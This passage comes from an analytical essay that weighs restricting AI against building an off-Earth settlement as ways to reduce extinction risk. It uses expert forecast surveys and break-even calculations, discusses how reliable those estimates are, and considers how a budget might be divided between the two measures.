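The Forecasting Research Institute's experts attributed about 67% of catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow. The break-even r is about 27% if AI's share is 67%, but if the share is 30%, even a perfect restriction comes out worse in this comparison.

The sceptics' row in the table may overstate the settlement's benefit, because someone who doubts that AI could end humanity may also doubt that pandemics could. The review *Extinction of the human species* found that extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely, and that the plausibility of extinction from nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage is unclear. If AI poses a 10% risk and everything else poses 0.4%, the settlement removes only 0.4 percentage points of risk.

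In the survey's rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Half of this risk would come after 2050, so it is too pessimistic to assume that all of it falls within 30 years. A restriction that began at the end of 2030 would still precede nine-tenths of it.

### Can anyone trust these numbers?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of this kind are far too unreliable to be useful. One good reason for doubt is that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve quickly, which may not make them good at predicting the next 75 years. Ten similar estimates from the database may also provide little more evidence than one. Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had talked to each other or seen each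 other's numbers.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but the researchers found that a model could already do it.

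Given these criticisms, no single estimate should be treated as a measurement. But a government choosing between the two measures still has to judge the risk, even if it never writes down a number. The break-even formula shows what follows from that judgement. Someone who thinks AI is most of the danger can prefer the settlement only if they believe that restriction would prevent very little of that danger or would create a serious risk of tyranny.

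### How much restriction might prevent

There is less evidence for r than for the risk from AI. The nearest published figure concerns one kind of misuse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams and colleagues asked experts for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3% normally and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also had to keep the best models' weights private and make the models resist jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

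Together, these measures would remove 89% of the risk that AI added. That is far above the break-even values, but it overstates what limiting access to AI can do, because screening DNA orders does not restrict AI. An epidemic of this size would also fall far short of extinction. Most importantly, the figure does not cover the risk from misaligned AI.

Suppose restriction prevents 89% of catastrophes from misuse and none from misalignment. In the original example, misuse would have to make up at least a quarter of the AI risk for r to reach 22%.

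Even that is too generous, because a settlement also does better against misuse. A virus that a terrorist designed with AI is no more likely to reach Mars than any other virus. If misuse makes up a quarter of the AI risk and the settlement saves humanity in half of those cases, the settlement removes 3.4 percentage points of risk instead of 2.2. To match it, the restriction would also have to prevent about 16% of catastrophes from misaligned AI, or 29% if it added a percentage point of risk from tyranny. It could do this if having fewer developers meant fewer chances to build a dangerous system, but not if the remaining developers all made the same mistake.

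The value of t is even more of a guess. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. But those countries might become democratic again, and the question was not about restricting AI. Among the AI safety leaders, 43 of 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to take over. Critics of the survey noted that the meeting's organisers had recommended reading that promoted this subject, so the result may partly reflect what respondents had just read.

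At a 10% risk from AI, each extra percentage point of tyranny risk raises the break-even r by ten percentage points. If restriction added 7.8 points of tyranny risk, it would have to prevent every AI catastrophe just to equal the settlement. The shares of cases the settlement is assumed to save, 50% for other threats and 2% for AI, are also guesses, and the example ignores any war the settlement might cause.

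### Doing both

The two measures act mainly on different threats, so their combined benefit is nearly the sum of their separate benefits. Suppose restriction prevents 30% of AI risk but adds one percentage point of tyranny risk. Alone, restriction lowers total risk by two percentage points, and the settlement alone lowers it by 2.2. Together they lower it by 4.14 points, from 14% to 9.86%. This is slightly less than the sum of 4.2 because restriction leaves fewer AI catastrophes for the settlement to survive. If the settlement takes 30 years and all the AI danger comes before then, the two together lower total risk by 3.4 points.

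There may not be enough money to do both well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour spending on all three layers when the budget is large, because the cheapest improvements to each layer run out first. Their analysis does not cover how to divide money between different threats. For that, Elga and colleagues (2025) multiply the chances of surviving each disaster to get the chance of surviving them all. The best division depends on how large each risk is and how much the money can reduce it.

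Suppose a budget could lower the risk from AI from 10% to 7%, or the risk from other threats from 4% to 2%, and each dollar spent on a threat lowers its risk by the same amount. Spending it all on AI gives an 89.3% chance of surviving both. Spending it all on the other threats gives 88.2%, and dividing it equally gives 88.8%. Splitting the money is better only if the first dollars spent on each threat do much more good than later ones. For a settlement, the later dollars may do more good than the first, because a half-built settlement cannot survive without Earth and so saves nobody.

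One measure might also interfere with the other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their calculation but give the example of travel restrictions in a pandemic, which could slow research on a treatment. Restricting AI might similarly slow the engineering that a settlement needs. If it delayed the settlement from 30 years to 40, the settlement would remove 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.4. That loss of 0.2 points is small if the restriction itself removes two.
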